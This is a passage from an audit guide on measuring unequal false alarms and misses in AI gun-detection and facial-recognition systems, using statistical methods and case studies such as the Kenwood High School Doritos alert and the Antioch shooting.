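A language model that reviews alerts can write out its reasoning before it answers, but every word takes time. An operator in a hurry might turn the reasoning off or limit its length, which can badly reduce accuracy. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that a model restricted to direct answers fell to around chance on hard logic problems, while a reasoning model stayed nearly perfect.

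Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning also affects bias. They gave models a shuffled list of words and two labels, and asked them to write one label next to each word. In the race and weapons test, the labels were "White" and "Black", and the list mixed weapons such as "revolver" with harmless items such as "wallet" and "phone". The score is:

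bias = share of weapons labeled "Black" + share of harmless items labeled "White" − 1

Random labeling scores about 0, and a perfectly stereotyped list scores 1. A model that labeled 80 percent of each set in the stereotyped way would score 0.6. Apsel and Jones ran 15 such tests, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

| Model | All 15 stereotypes, without → with reasoning | Race and weapons, without → with reasoning |
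|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.41 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 → 0.18 | 0.52 → 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

Reasoning cut the average score by about two-thirds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and roughly halved their association between Black people and weapons. It didn't significantly change the average for the other two. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. The Llama result is weak evidence because the prompt told the model to think step by step but also to include no additional text. Even where the average fell, some scores rose. On the stereotype about age, OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, scored 0.75, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.47.

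The researchers then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near unpleasant words, while "restore" often appears near pleasant ones. The models reproduced these associations, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers trained the models to follow, which would affect only the biases that the training covered. If so, reasoning might not remove an association between long coats and guns.

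In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, however, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models similar tests on medical subjects and found that reasoning step by step did not significantly reduce bias. Longer reasoning isn't always better either. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found more bias and lower accuracy when a model changed direction three or more times, though hard questions may have caused both the changes and the errors.

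A cap on reasoning could also affect some cases more than others. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that five models used while sorting words under instructions that either matched or contradicted a stereotype. In one test, a model had to sort "Steve" into "career" or "family". OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the instructions contradicted the stereotype, and the difference was at least half a standard deviation in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in the same direction, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on tests of race and gender.

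If a model needs about 100 tokens for a case that fits a stereotype and 153 for one that doesn't, a cap of 120 would mostly cut off the second kind, such as a Black man holding a wallet. Lee and Lai set no tight limit and leave that test to future research, so their study doesn't show whether errors would follow this pattern. Auditors should still log tokens as they log decision time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that in content moderation decisions, cases on which models used more tokens also took people longer. When token use doubled, human response times were 6 to 21 percent longer, depending on the model.

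Refusals were also unevenly distributed, with about 85 percent of o3-mini's coming when the instructions contradicted the stereotype and 84 percent of Claude's coming when they matched it. Dropping refusals from a test could therefore hide a difference between groups, just as dropping timeouts can.

A model's quick answers and written reasoning may not correspond to human intuition and deliberation. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) compared networks of words, using free associations to represent fast thinking and definitions and categories to represent slow thinking. In the networks built from human data, gender bias was lower in the slow structures, but two language models showed no consistent pattern. The study compared how knowledge is organized and did not time anyone, so it can't show what a deadline does, but it is a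 reason not to expect slower processing to reduce bias in a model just because it does so in people.

### From word lists to pictures of armed people

Word-association results can help an auditor decide what to test, but they can't predict the outcome. A word list has no right answer, so a model may fall back on a stereotype for lack of the evidence that a clear photograph of a phone would provide. The word test also states the person's race outright, while a photograph may show only a hand. Most gun detectors write no reasoning, so these results are relevant mainly to the language models that might review their alerts.

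Apsel and Jones caution that lower scores may not mean fairer behavior in practice. Jia and colleagues did find that stronger word associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical scenarios, but those choices were also made from text.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found that vision-language models routinely inferred threat or illness from pictures of faces when they should have declined to answer. The worst model did so on 99 percent of the questions that could not be answered from its input. Reasoning may not correct a biased answer. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on pictures in which one element broke a repeated pattern. More reasoning cut one model's rate of biased answers from 93 to about 40 percent, but other models often described the odd element correctly and then gave the answer that fit the pattern. These pictures did not show people, but a reviewer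 could make the same mistake by describing a phone and then reporting a gun.

The auditor should therefore test the reviewing model on the matched pictures with reasoning on, off and capped at the operator's limit, and let it answer "cannot tell". A 30-second review at a school may leave time for some reasoning, but the quarter of a second available to a pistol does not, so good results from a model that reasons at length would be no evidence that the pistol is safe.

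## Fourth step: count errors that are rare

If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless people in one group and 2 in 10,000 in another, a matched test with 3,000 pictures per group could easily miss the difference. The chance of no false alarms is 74 percent (0.9999^3,000) for the first group and 55 percent for the second. The auditor would therefore see no false alarms for either group about 41 percent of the time, and might report that the detector treats them equally.

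### How many cases a test needs

The auditor should work out the size of the test before running it.

1. Choose two false alarm rates, p₁ and p₂, that the test must be able to tell apart.
2. Choose the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The usual 5 percent corresponds to a z value of 1.96.
3. Choose the power, the chance of finding the difference if it does exist. A power of 80 percent corresponds to a z value of 0.84.
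4. Calculate the number of harmless cases:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor is about 7.85 before rounding. Players in the second study of the 2002 shooting task shot 12 percent of unarmed White men and 16.5 percent of unarmed Black men. Telling those rates apart takes 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1378) ÷ 0.045², or about 940 harmless cases per group. Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 takes 7.85 × 0.00025 ÷ 0.00005², or about 785,000 per group.

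The second group's rate is 1.4 or 1.5 times the first group's in both examples, and both tests would produce roughly 80 to 160 false alarms per group. The second has to be so much larger because each false alarm takes thousands of cases to find. If the first group's rate is 1 in 10,000, the requirements are:

| Second group's rate | Harmless cases per group | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
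| 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 79 and 118 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 235,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 78,500 | 8 and 24 |

Even with 100,000 cases per group, a test would detect the first of these differences only about 17 percent of the time and the second about 45 percent. The formula becomes unreliable when either group is expected to produce fewer than about ten false alarms. In that case, the auditor can simulate the test a few thousand times and count how often it detects the difference.

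Some disparities are large enough to show up in a small test. The technology news site DIGIT reported on a test of software that British police use to search for faces in still images. The false alarm rates were 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for White people. The formula suggests that fewer than 200 searches per group would usually reveal a gap that wide.

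### When a test finds no errors

If a test of n cases produces no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Auditors can use this estimate, called the rule of three, to set an upper limit on the rate. The limit is the rate p that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

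With no false alarms in 300 harmless cases, the rate could still be about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, it takes about 47,000 cases, and if two occur, about 63,000.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Unlike gun detectors, it has published tests that report results by demographic group. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test in which Britain's National Physical Laboratory sent about 400 volunteers past police cameras in London and Cardiff, then compared the footage with 178,000 photographs of other people. At a match threshold of 0.64 there were no false alarms, and Mansfield put the false-alarm rate at zero for every group.

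National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a second product on the same footage, lists 111 Black volunteers. By the rule of three, the rate for Black people in the first test could have been as high as 3 ÷ 111, or 2.7 percent. Police watchlists are much shorter, and with 10,000 photographs this upper limit falls to about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 660. British police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so zero errors among 111 people cannot show that the software meets it. The true rate is probably much lower than the upper limit, since even at a looser threshold of 0.60 the overall rate was about 1 in 6,000.

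### Intervals for the gap and the ratio

When there are some false alarms to count, the auditor should give a confidence interval for both the gap between the groups and the ratio of their rates. If the groups have x and y false alarms in n cases each, and errors are rare, the 95 percent intervals are roughly:

gap: (y − x) ÷ n, plus or minus 1.96 × √(x + y) ÷ n

ratio: y ÷ x, multiplied and divided by e^(1.96 × √(1/x + 1/y))

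Suppose the detector raises 10 false alarms in 100,000 cases for one group and 20 in 100,000 for the other. The gap is 10 per 100,000, with an interval from −0.7 to 20.7, and the ratio is 2, with an interval from 0.94 to 4.3. A vendor could correctly say that the difference is not statistically significant, even though the second group's rate might be four times the first's.

The system should therefore pass only if the interval stays within the limits that the auditor set beforehand. This requires many test cases. Suppose the limit is a ratio of 1.25 and the two groups' true rates are equal. For an 80 percent chance that the upper end of the interval falls below the limit, the test must produce about 315 false alarms per group. If 1 in 10,000 harmless cases causes a false alarm, the test needs more than 3 million harmless cases per group. Many auditors will have to report that the question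 is unresolved.

Small counts can be informative when the imbalance is extreme. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had 10 false alarms, 8 of them involving Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

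That depends on how many of the passers-by were Black. If a quarter were, and everyone faced the same risk, 8 or more of the 10 false alarms would involve Black people only about 4 times in 10,000. Black people would have to make up at least 44 percent of the faces scanned for a standard exact test to find no significant difference, and at 44 percent their false alarm rate would still have been about five times everyone else's. That share would be very high for London, although Green London Assembly member Garbett (2026) says in the report *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police use the cameras more in areas with above-average Black, Asian or Mixed populations.

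The watchlist might explain the imbalance. If most of the people on it are Black, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble one of them. The force could fix that more easily than a fault in the software, but the effect on the people wrongly stopped is the same.

### Repeated pictures and many groups

The formulas above assume that every case is independent, but pictures of the same person are not. An approximate correction is:

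effective number of cases = pictures ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of pictures of each person, and r is the correlation between errors on pictures of the same person. The matched set has 3,000 pictures per group, 150 of each of 20 people. If r is 0.05, each group's pictures give about as much information as 355 independent pictures. Filming more people therefore helps much more than filming the same people again.

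The face recognition tests had this problem too. The laboratory asked each volunteer to walk past the cameras ten times. If they all did, the published rates imply about a dozen false alarms from seven people in the first test, and about seven false alarms from three people in the second. Counting each walk as a separate case would make the results look more certain than they are.

To get a reliable interval, the auditor can draw people from each group at random, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, until the sample is as large as the original. Each person's pictures stay together, and the auditor recalculates the gap from the new sample. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval.

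Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding disparities that aren't there. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The auditor can divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.25 percent here, but each comparison then needs nearly twice as many cases.

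The National Physical Laboratory made no such correction in 2026, noting that a stricter standard makes real differences easier to miss. A reasonable compromise is to apply the correction to the few groups chosen in advance and treat a significant result for any other group as a reason to collect new data on it.

### What to do when data are short

Most auditors cannot collect 785,000 harmless cases per group. They can get more information from a smaller test, but every method of doing so adds an assumption.

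One option is to make the test harder so that it produces more errors. Mansfield used a watchlist more than ten times the usual size and tried several match thresholds. At a threshold of 0.60, seven people were falsely flagged and the groups did not differ significantly. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, police cited this as evidence that the system was unbiased, and Professor Pete Fussey objected that it rested on "just seven false matches". At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or White people were falsely flagged. The second product followed the same pattern, with three people falsely flagged at a threshold of 55 and a significant difference between groups at 50.

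Mansfield judged the false alarm rates equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above. It seems more likely that the difference persists at those thresholds and the test produced too few errors to measure it. As in the Google Vision example, a higher threshold can reduce false alarms for both groups while increasing the ratio between them. The 8 in 10 figure from London's streets is consistent with this.

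For a gun detector, the auditor could lower the alert threshold, dim the lights or use phones half hidden by a hand. But some errors in a hard test may never occur in use, and the disparity in the test may be larger or smaller than in use.

Auditors can also compare the detector's scores instead of counting its alerts. If the scores for harmless objects follow bell curves of the same width in both groups, false alarm rates of 1 and 1.5 in 10,000 correspond to average scores about 0.10 standard deviations apart. Detecting that difference takes only about 1,460 independent cases per group.

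A group's average score barely reflects the far end of the curve, where false alarms occur. Suppose 1 in 5,000 members of one group uses a metal crutch that always triggers an alert. The crutches add 2 false alarms per 10,000 members, but even if each one scores four standard deviations above the group's average, they raise that average by less than 0.001 standard deviations.

Combining sites gives the auditor more false alarms to count, but it can also create a disparity between groups that doesn't exist at any single site. For example, a dark entrance might have 10 false alarms per 10,000 people and a bright one 1 per 10,000, with the same rates for both groups. If 90,000 members of group B use the dark entrance and 10,000 use the bright one, they set off 91 false alarms. If 10,000 members of group A use the dark entrance and 90,000 use the bright one, they set off 19. The auditor should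 compare the groups within each site first and then combine the results.

He should also check whether the data overlap. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alarms in a year from more than three million faces. Some of these may be among the 10 already counted, so adding the two figures could count some errors twice.

Finally, the operator can log near-alerts (cases that score just below the threshold) along with a random sample of everything else. Near-alerts are more common than alerts and come from the real cameras, but the objects that cause them may not be the ones that cause false alarms. The logs also conflict with privacy. According to the BBC, London police delete a passer-by's biometric data immediately if there is no match. This protects people from being tracked, but it removes information an auditor would need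 to calculate rates by group. Observers could supply a rough estimate by counting passers-by on randomly chosen days.

### Unequal exposure to cameras

Even if a detector has the same false alarm rate for everyone, people who pass more cameras can expect more false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 passages for everyone. Over 180 school days, a student who passes 4 cameras a day has a 7 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and a student who passes 16 has a 25 percent chance. The second student can expect four times as many false alarms as the first.

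*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes systems in which false flags increase much faster than exposure. These systems check each person against many suspicious indicators, such as visits to places where crimes occurred, and flag anyone who matches enough of them. In one example, a system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone with at least three matches. Two neighborhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents. The chance that a resident matches any given indicator is 0.5 percent in neighborhood A and 2 percent in neighborhood B, which is watched more heavily, so residents average 0.5 matches in A and 2 in B. The system flags about 1,400 people in A and 32,300 in B, more than 20 times as many for four times the exposure.

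The amplification comes from requiring several matches. When matches are rare, four times the exposure makes one match about 4 times as likely, but three matches about 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as likely. The ratio is smaller in the example because matches are fairly common. Changing the rule changes it a great deal:

| Matches needed | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 86% | 2.2 |
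| Three | 1.4% | 32% | 22 |
| Five | 0.02% | 5.3% | 306 |
| Three in A, six in B | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.2 |

Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot eliminate the disparity and that only equal surveillance can. The third row supports this for a single threshold, though raising that threshold also spares about 27,000 people in B. The last row contradicts it, because a threshold that rises with exposure nearly equalizes the rates. The drawback is that a guilty person in B would need six matches to be noticed, and the model cannot measure the effect of this because it covers only innocent people.

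The result also depends on matches being independent. If they come in groups of three, perhaps because one visit to a busy station triggers three indicators, a single visit is enough to flag someone. The rates become 15 and 49 percent, and the ratio falls to about 3.

Pollanen suggests that differences between individuals within a neighborhood may increase the disparity. They can increase the gap but not the ratio. If half the residents of each neighborhood have no exposure and the rest have twice the average, the gap widens from 31 to 34 percentage points while the ratio drops from 22 to 9.5.

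A gun detector that sends an alert after one picture has no such amplification, so the proportional calculation applies. The steeper calculation would matter if a school searched students only after their third alert. An auditor should therefore find out what the operator does with repeated alerts, and report false alarms per student per year as well as per passage.

### Precision when almost nobody is armed

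Rare guns cause a separate difficulty. Suppose people pass a school district's cameras 10 million times, and on 10 of those occasions someone is visibly carrying a gun. A detector with a 95 percent hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces:

true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.0001 = about 1,000

precision: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 = 0.94 percent

A perfect hit rate would add half a true alert. Precision would rise to about 9 percent if the false alarm rate fell to 1 in 100,000, and to 50 percent if it fell to about 1 in a million.

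Ten guns are also far too few to measure misses. If the detector caught all ten, its hit rate could still be as low as 74 percent. Telling a 5 percent miss rate in one group from a 10 percent miss rate in another takes about 430 guns per group. To get that many, the auditor has to stage tests with replicas.

A large trial can still reveal little about unequal errors. British rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in London, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). One false match is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 90,000. A single error also has to fall in one group or another, so it provides no useful evidence about whether error rates differ between groups.

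### The Hempfield trial

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a CurvePoint system meant to detect concealed guns by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. The company installed it at five doorways in December 2025. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the system had reached 95 percent accuracy and a 4 percent false alarm rate in laboratory tests (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*).

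Smith used these numbers in different ways. In CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, he gave 95 percent as the current model's accuracy. In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, 95 percent was the accuracy he had promised the first schools, under contracts they could end if the system fell short. Nobody had independently audited the system. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the company to publish its data and pay for an outside test.

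Even if both numbers were right, the system would have been unworkable. The superintendent of another district in the pilot told Reese that about 1,000 students typically enter a high school within 20 to 25 minutes. A 4 percent false alarm rate would mean 40 false alarms each morning, or one every 30 to 38 seconds, and 7,200 over a 180-day school year. If one student brought a gun on one day that year, fewer than 1 alert in 7,000 would be correct.

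The school's system did worse than that, judging by the superintendent's comments. The sensors kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school turned them off. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent said of the system's accuracy, TechSpot reported in November 2026. If he meant the share of students it judged correctly, there were more than 50 false alarms per 1,000 students, because almost every error in a school without guns is a false alarm. But "accuracy" can also mean the hit rate. Even a high share of correct judgments wouldn't show that the system detects guns, because a detector that never sent an alert would be right about nearly every student.

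The trial therefore identified objects that a laboratory test should have included, which the stated accuracy could not do. Like any record of alerts, it provides less information about misses. The software was still learning from the students during the trial. An auditor should count errors on a fixed version, because otherwise the total combines errors from several versions.

Smith replied that Hempfield was a test site, not a working deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The district will get its money back. Agreeing on criteria beforehand was sensible, but allowing a 4 percent false alarm rate was far too lenient. A school of 1,000 students that could tolerate one mistaken search a week would need a rate 200 times lower, or 1 in 5,000.

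The auditor should also check which students set off the false alarms. Forty false alarms a morning could come from different students each day, or from the same 40 who carry metal bottles or wear leg braces. In the second case the overall false alarm rate is still 4 percent, but the rate for those students is 100 percent, and staff could stop each of them 180 times a year.

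## Fifth step: test the chain from alert to armed response

A false alarm from a school camera harms nobody until people act on it. An alert may pass through a vendor's reviewer, a district safety manager, a principal and a police dispatcher before it reaches an armed officer. Each person along the way can stop a false alarm or pass it on. If they pass on a larger share of the false alarms about one group, police will respond to that group more often, even if the detector produces false alarms at the same rate for every group. An audit therefore has to cover everyone who acts on the alerts.

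Small differences at each stage multiply, as in this invented example.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless people pass a camera | 10 million | 10 million | 1.0 |
| The software flags them | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| The vendor's reviewers forward the alert | 40 (4%) | 60 (5%) | 1.5 |
| School staff send police | 4 (10%) | 9 (15%) | 2.25 |

Group B's rate is at most 1.5 times group A's at any one stage, yet its members are 2.25 times as likely to face armed police. An auditor who waited for real incidents would have only 13 to count, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from 0.7 to 7.3. Auditors need staged alerts to test the later steps, because real alerts rarely get that far.

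### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Four football players were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after practice when an Omnilert camera alert brought armed police. One player, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. The middle column below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police. The right column contains allegations from the lawsuit the students filed on November 17, 2026, as reported in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

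| Time | Official timeline | What the students allege |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review | The software gave a 90 percent confidence that it saw a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the image without catching the mistake |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | The system sent a second text announcing the cancellation |
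| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | The principal never acknowledged the cancellation and sent the officer a screenshot, which the officer forwarded |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | At least six cruisers and eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four students |

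No court has tested the allegations, but some are not really in dispute. The Baltimore Banner also reported that police drew their guns, and school officials told the newspaper that the principal didn't know about the cancellation when she made her report.

The review itself worked, as three people looked at the picture and rejected it within two minutes. But the principal's report came 11 minutes later, and police arrived six minutes after that. Checking the alert's status at any point in those 17 minutes would have shown that it was no longer active.

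Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook a cancellation text. She tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

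Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the district's rules, only trained staff in its safety department may validate or cancel an alert, and principals receive alerts "for awareness". This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a principal who sees what looks like an armed student outside her school has a strong reason to call someone. An unnecessary call seems much less harmful than a shooting, so she will probably need less evidence than a reviewer who sees false alarms every week. By sending her the picture, the district added a decision-maker with a lower criterion, who could unintentionally override the reviewers.

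Information was also lost between the alert and the armed response. The software had flagged an object in an image, but the first officer was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire* reports that the police department said its officers acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Even if that is right, somebody had left out that trained reviewers had already rejected the alert. The students allege that an officer explained after the search, "It's the Omnilert", so at least one officer may have known the source by then, though it is unclear when he learned it.

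A false alarm from the same product can end differently. The next month, a reported false Omnilert alert at Parkville High, also in Baltimore County, led to students being moved, according to the AI Incident Database. An auditor who counted only the software's mistakes would treat the two events as equal.

### The inspector general's finding of no bias

The inspector general's office had received complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of color. In its November 2025 report, the office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, it reached this conclusion because the software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

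That describes the software's intended input but doesn't test its errors, which can differ by race even if the software has no label for race. The investigators attributed the false alarm to the position and angle of Allen's hand and, according to Matthews, the reflective properties of the object. A company spokesperson also mentioned the lighting on the bag. Skin tone could affect how an object stands out against a hand in poor light.

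None of this shows that Allen's skin tone contributed. One alert can't show bias or rule it out. Investigators could have run a matched test on the same benches at the same time of evening, with the same bag and software version.

The report's two percentages don't answer the question either. Matthews writes that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded over two years required police. Out of 10,000 flags, this means:

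filtered out by Omnilert's staff: 9,600

forwarded to the district: 400

required police: fewer than 4

These figures describe how much work people had to do, not how often the software was wrong about harmless people. Omnilert's *Experts share the value of AI security technology* draws on a radio interview with Richard Henry, the inspector general. The dismissed alerts it describes showed police officers, cadets in a school military program, props for plays and a game called Senior Assassin. If the software flagged an officer's pistol, it correctly found a gun, although nobody needed to respond.

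The averages can also hide a difference between groups. If two groups drew equal numbers of flags, and the reviewers filtered out 97 percent of the first group's and 95 percent of the second's, the overall figure would be 96 percent, even though the reviewers forwarded 3 percent of the flags about the first group and 5 percent of those about the second.

In the same interview, Henry said that "this system works 100% of the time". He may have meant that the steps ran as designed whenever the software raised an alert. He can't have known that the software found every gun, because a missed gun produces no alert to investigate.

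The complaint was also about the principal. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been White, and a statement about what the software considers is irrelevant to that question.

The district probably has enough records to test for unequal errors. According to The Baltimore Banner, staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. An auditor could proceed as follows:

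1. Remove the alerts that show real guns, and count replicas separately.
2. Ask two people who don't know what happened next to record the skin tone of the person in each remaining image.
3. Sample ordinary footage from the same cameras to estimate how often members of each group walk past.
4. Compare false alarms per passage within each camera, and then combine the cameras.
5. Compare how often reviewers canceled the alerts about each group, how long they took, and how often somebody called the police.

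Suppose 2,000 false alarms remain, 1,200 about group B and 800 about group A, and the groups pass the cameras equally often. Group B's false-alarm rate is then 1.5 times group A's, with an interval from about 1.37 to 1.64. Most auditors will have far less precise estimates. Repeated alerts about the same person and errors in estimating the traffic would widen the interval, but a difference of this size should still be detectable. Because these are only the alerts that reviewers forwarded, the gap could come from either the software or the reviewers. To separate the two, an auditor would need Omnilert to supply the 96 percent of alerts that reviewers did not forward.

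Neither The Baltimore Banner nor Matthews mentions any comparison of error rates by race, and outsiders can't easily make one. Education Week (2026) reports that no federal agency tracks the use of AI weapons detection. A two-year Maryland study of school weapons detection will omit information about individual schools from its published reports, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025).

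### The missed gun at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. The school's Omnilert software raised no alert about his pistol.

The explanations differ. The day after the shooting, a district spokesman said the gunman had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible, ABC 17 News reported. After a wounded student sued in May 2026, Omnilert told WPLN News that the software "did not malfunction in any way" and that the district had chosen not to install it on cameras covering that area, according to *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The student argues that Omnilert failed to disclose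 how much its product depends on camera placement, distance and lighting.

Who is legally responsible depends on which explanation is right. For the people in the cafeteria, it was a miss in any case, so an auditor should report two hit rates, one for guns that a camera could see clearly and one for the school as a whole:

school's hit rate = share of guns in clear view of a camera × software's hit rate × share of real alerts that reviewers forward × share that school staff act on

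If cameras have a clear view of 60 percent of the places where someone might draw a gun, and each of the other figures is 95 percent, the school's hit rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 51 percent, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 95 percent. If the schools with the fewest and oldest cameras mostly serve one group, the same software gives that group less protection because it misses more guns.

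The formula also shows that human review, like a veto, can reduce false alarms but can only increase misses. If Baltimore County's staff received 3,000 alerts in two years, and these were 4 percent of the flags, Omnilert's reviewers looked at about 75,000 flags from that district, or roughly 100 a day. People who reject nearly everything they see may, like baggage screeners, start to miss real threats.

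The alert threshold can't explain both the false alarm at Kenwood and the miss at Antioch. A lower threshold couldn't have revealed the gun at Antioch, which was out of sight. A higher one might have prevented the Kenwood alert, but it would also have missed more guns, and a cancellation that reached everyone would have stopped the response anyway. We also can't estimate how common either error is from one case of each. The six guns that Carder mentions don't help with that estimate, because he describes the system that found them only as "similar" to the one at Antioch.

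### When people follow bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless machine advice about a threat. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

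After the participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's response was random, although its introduction had warned them that it could be wrong. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
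| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The university's summary, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), describes this as a fall from about 70 percent correct to about 50 percent. That is roughly true of the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over all trials fell to about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second.

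The participants did not follow the robot blindly. In the first experiment, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. The figures for the second experiment imply that they gave up more of their correct answers (70 percent) than their wrong ones (62 percent). This conflicts with the paper's statistical model, so those figures may contain an error.

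Changing an answer would have been sensible if the robot had been accurate. If a person is right 72 percent of the time, a robot is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the robot is right in about 69 percent of their disagreements. The participants' mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

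A humanlike appearance made little difference. The least humanlike robot's answers appeared in a text box, and people still changed their own answers in 65 percent of the cases where the two differed. This is relevant to gun detectors because their alerts usually consist of an image and some text.

It is less clear how far the result applies to people who review gun alerts. The drone operators in the study had unlimited time to answer but had to rely on memory, whereas a reviewer can look at the picture again. Holbrook and colleagues also didn't vary anyone's race. The reviewers in Baltimore County rejected nearly everything the software flagged, so they clearly did not defer to it. They had seen it make mistakes, which the drone operators had not. A principal who receives one alert a year is probably more like the drone operators.

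A confidence figure may make a principal trust an alert more. The students allege that the Kenwood alert came with a confidence figure of 90 percent. If this were a true probability, nine out of ten such alerts would show a gun. That is hard to believe when fewer than 1 percent of forwarded alerts required police, even allowing for alerts triggered by officers' guns and replicas. The auditor can check by collecting every alert with a score near 90 percent and counting how many show a gun.

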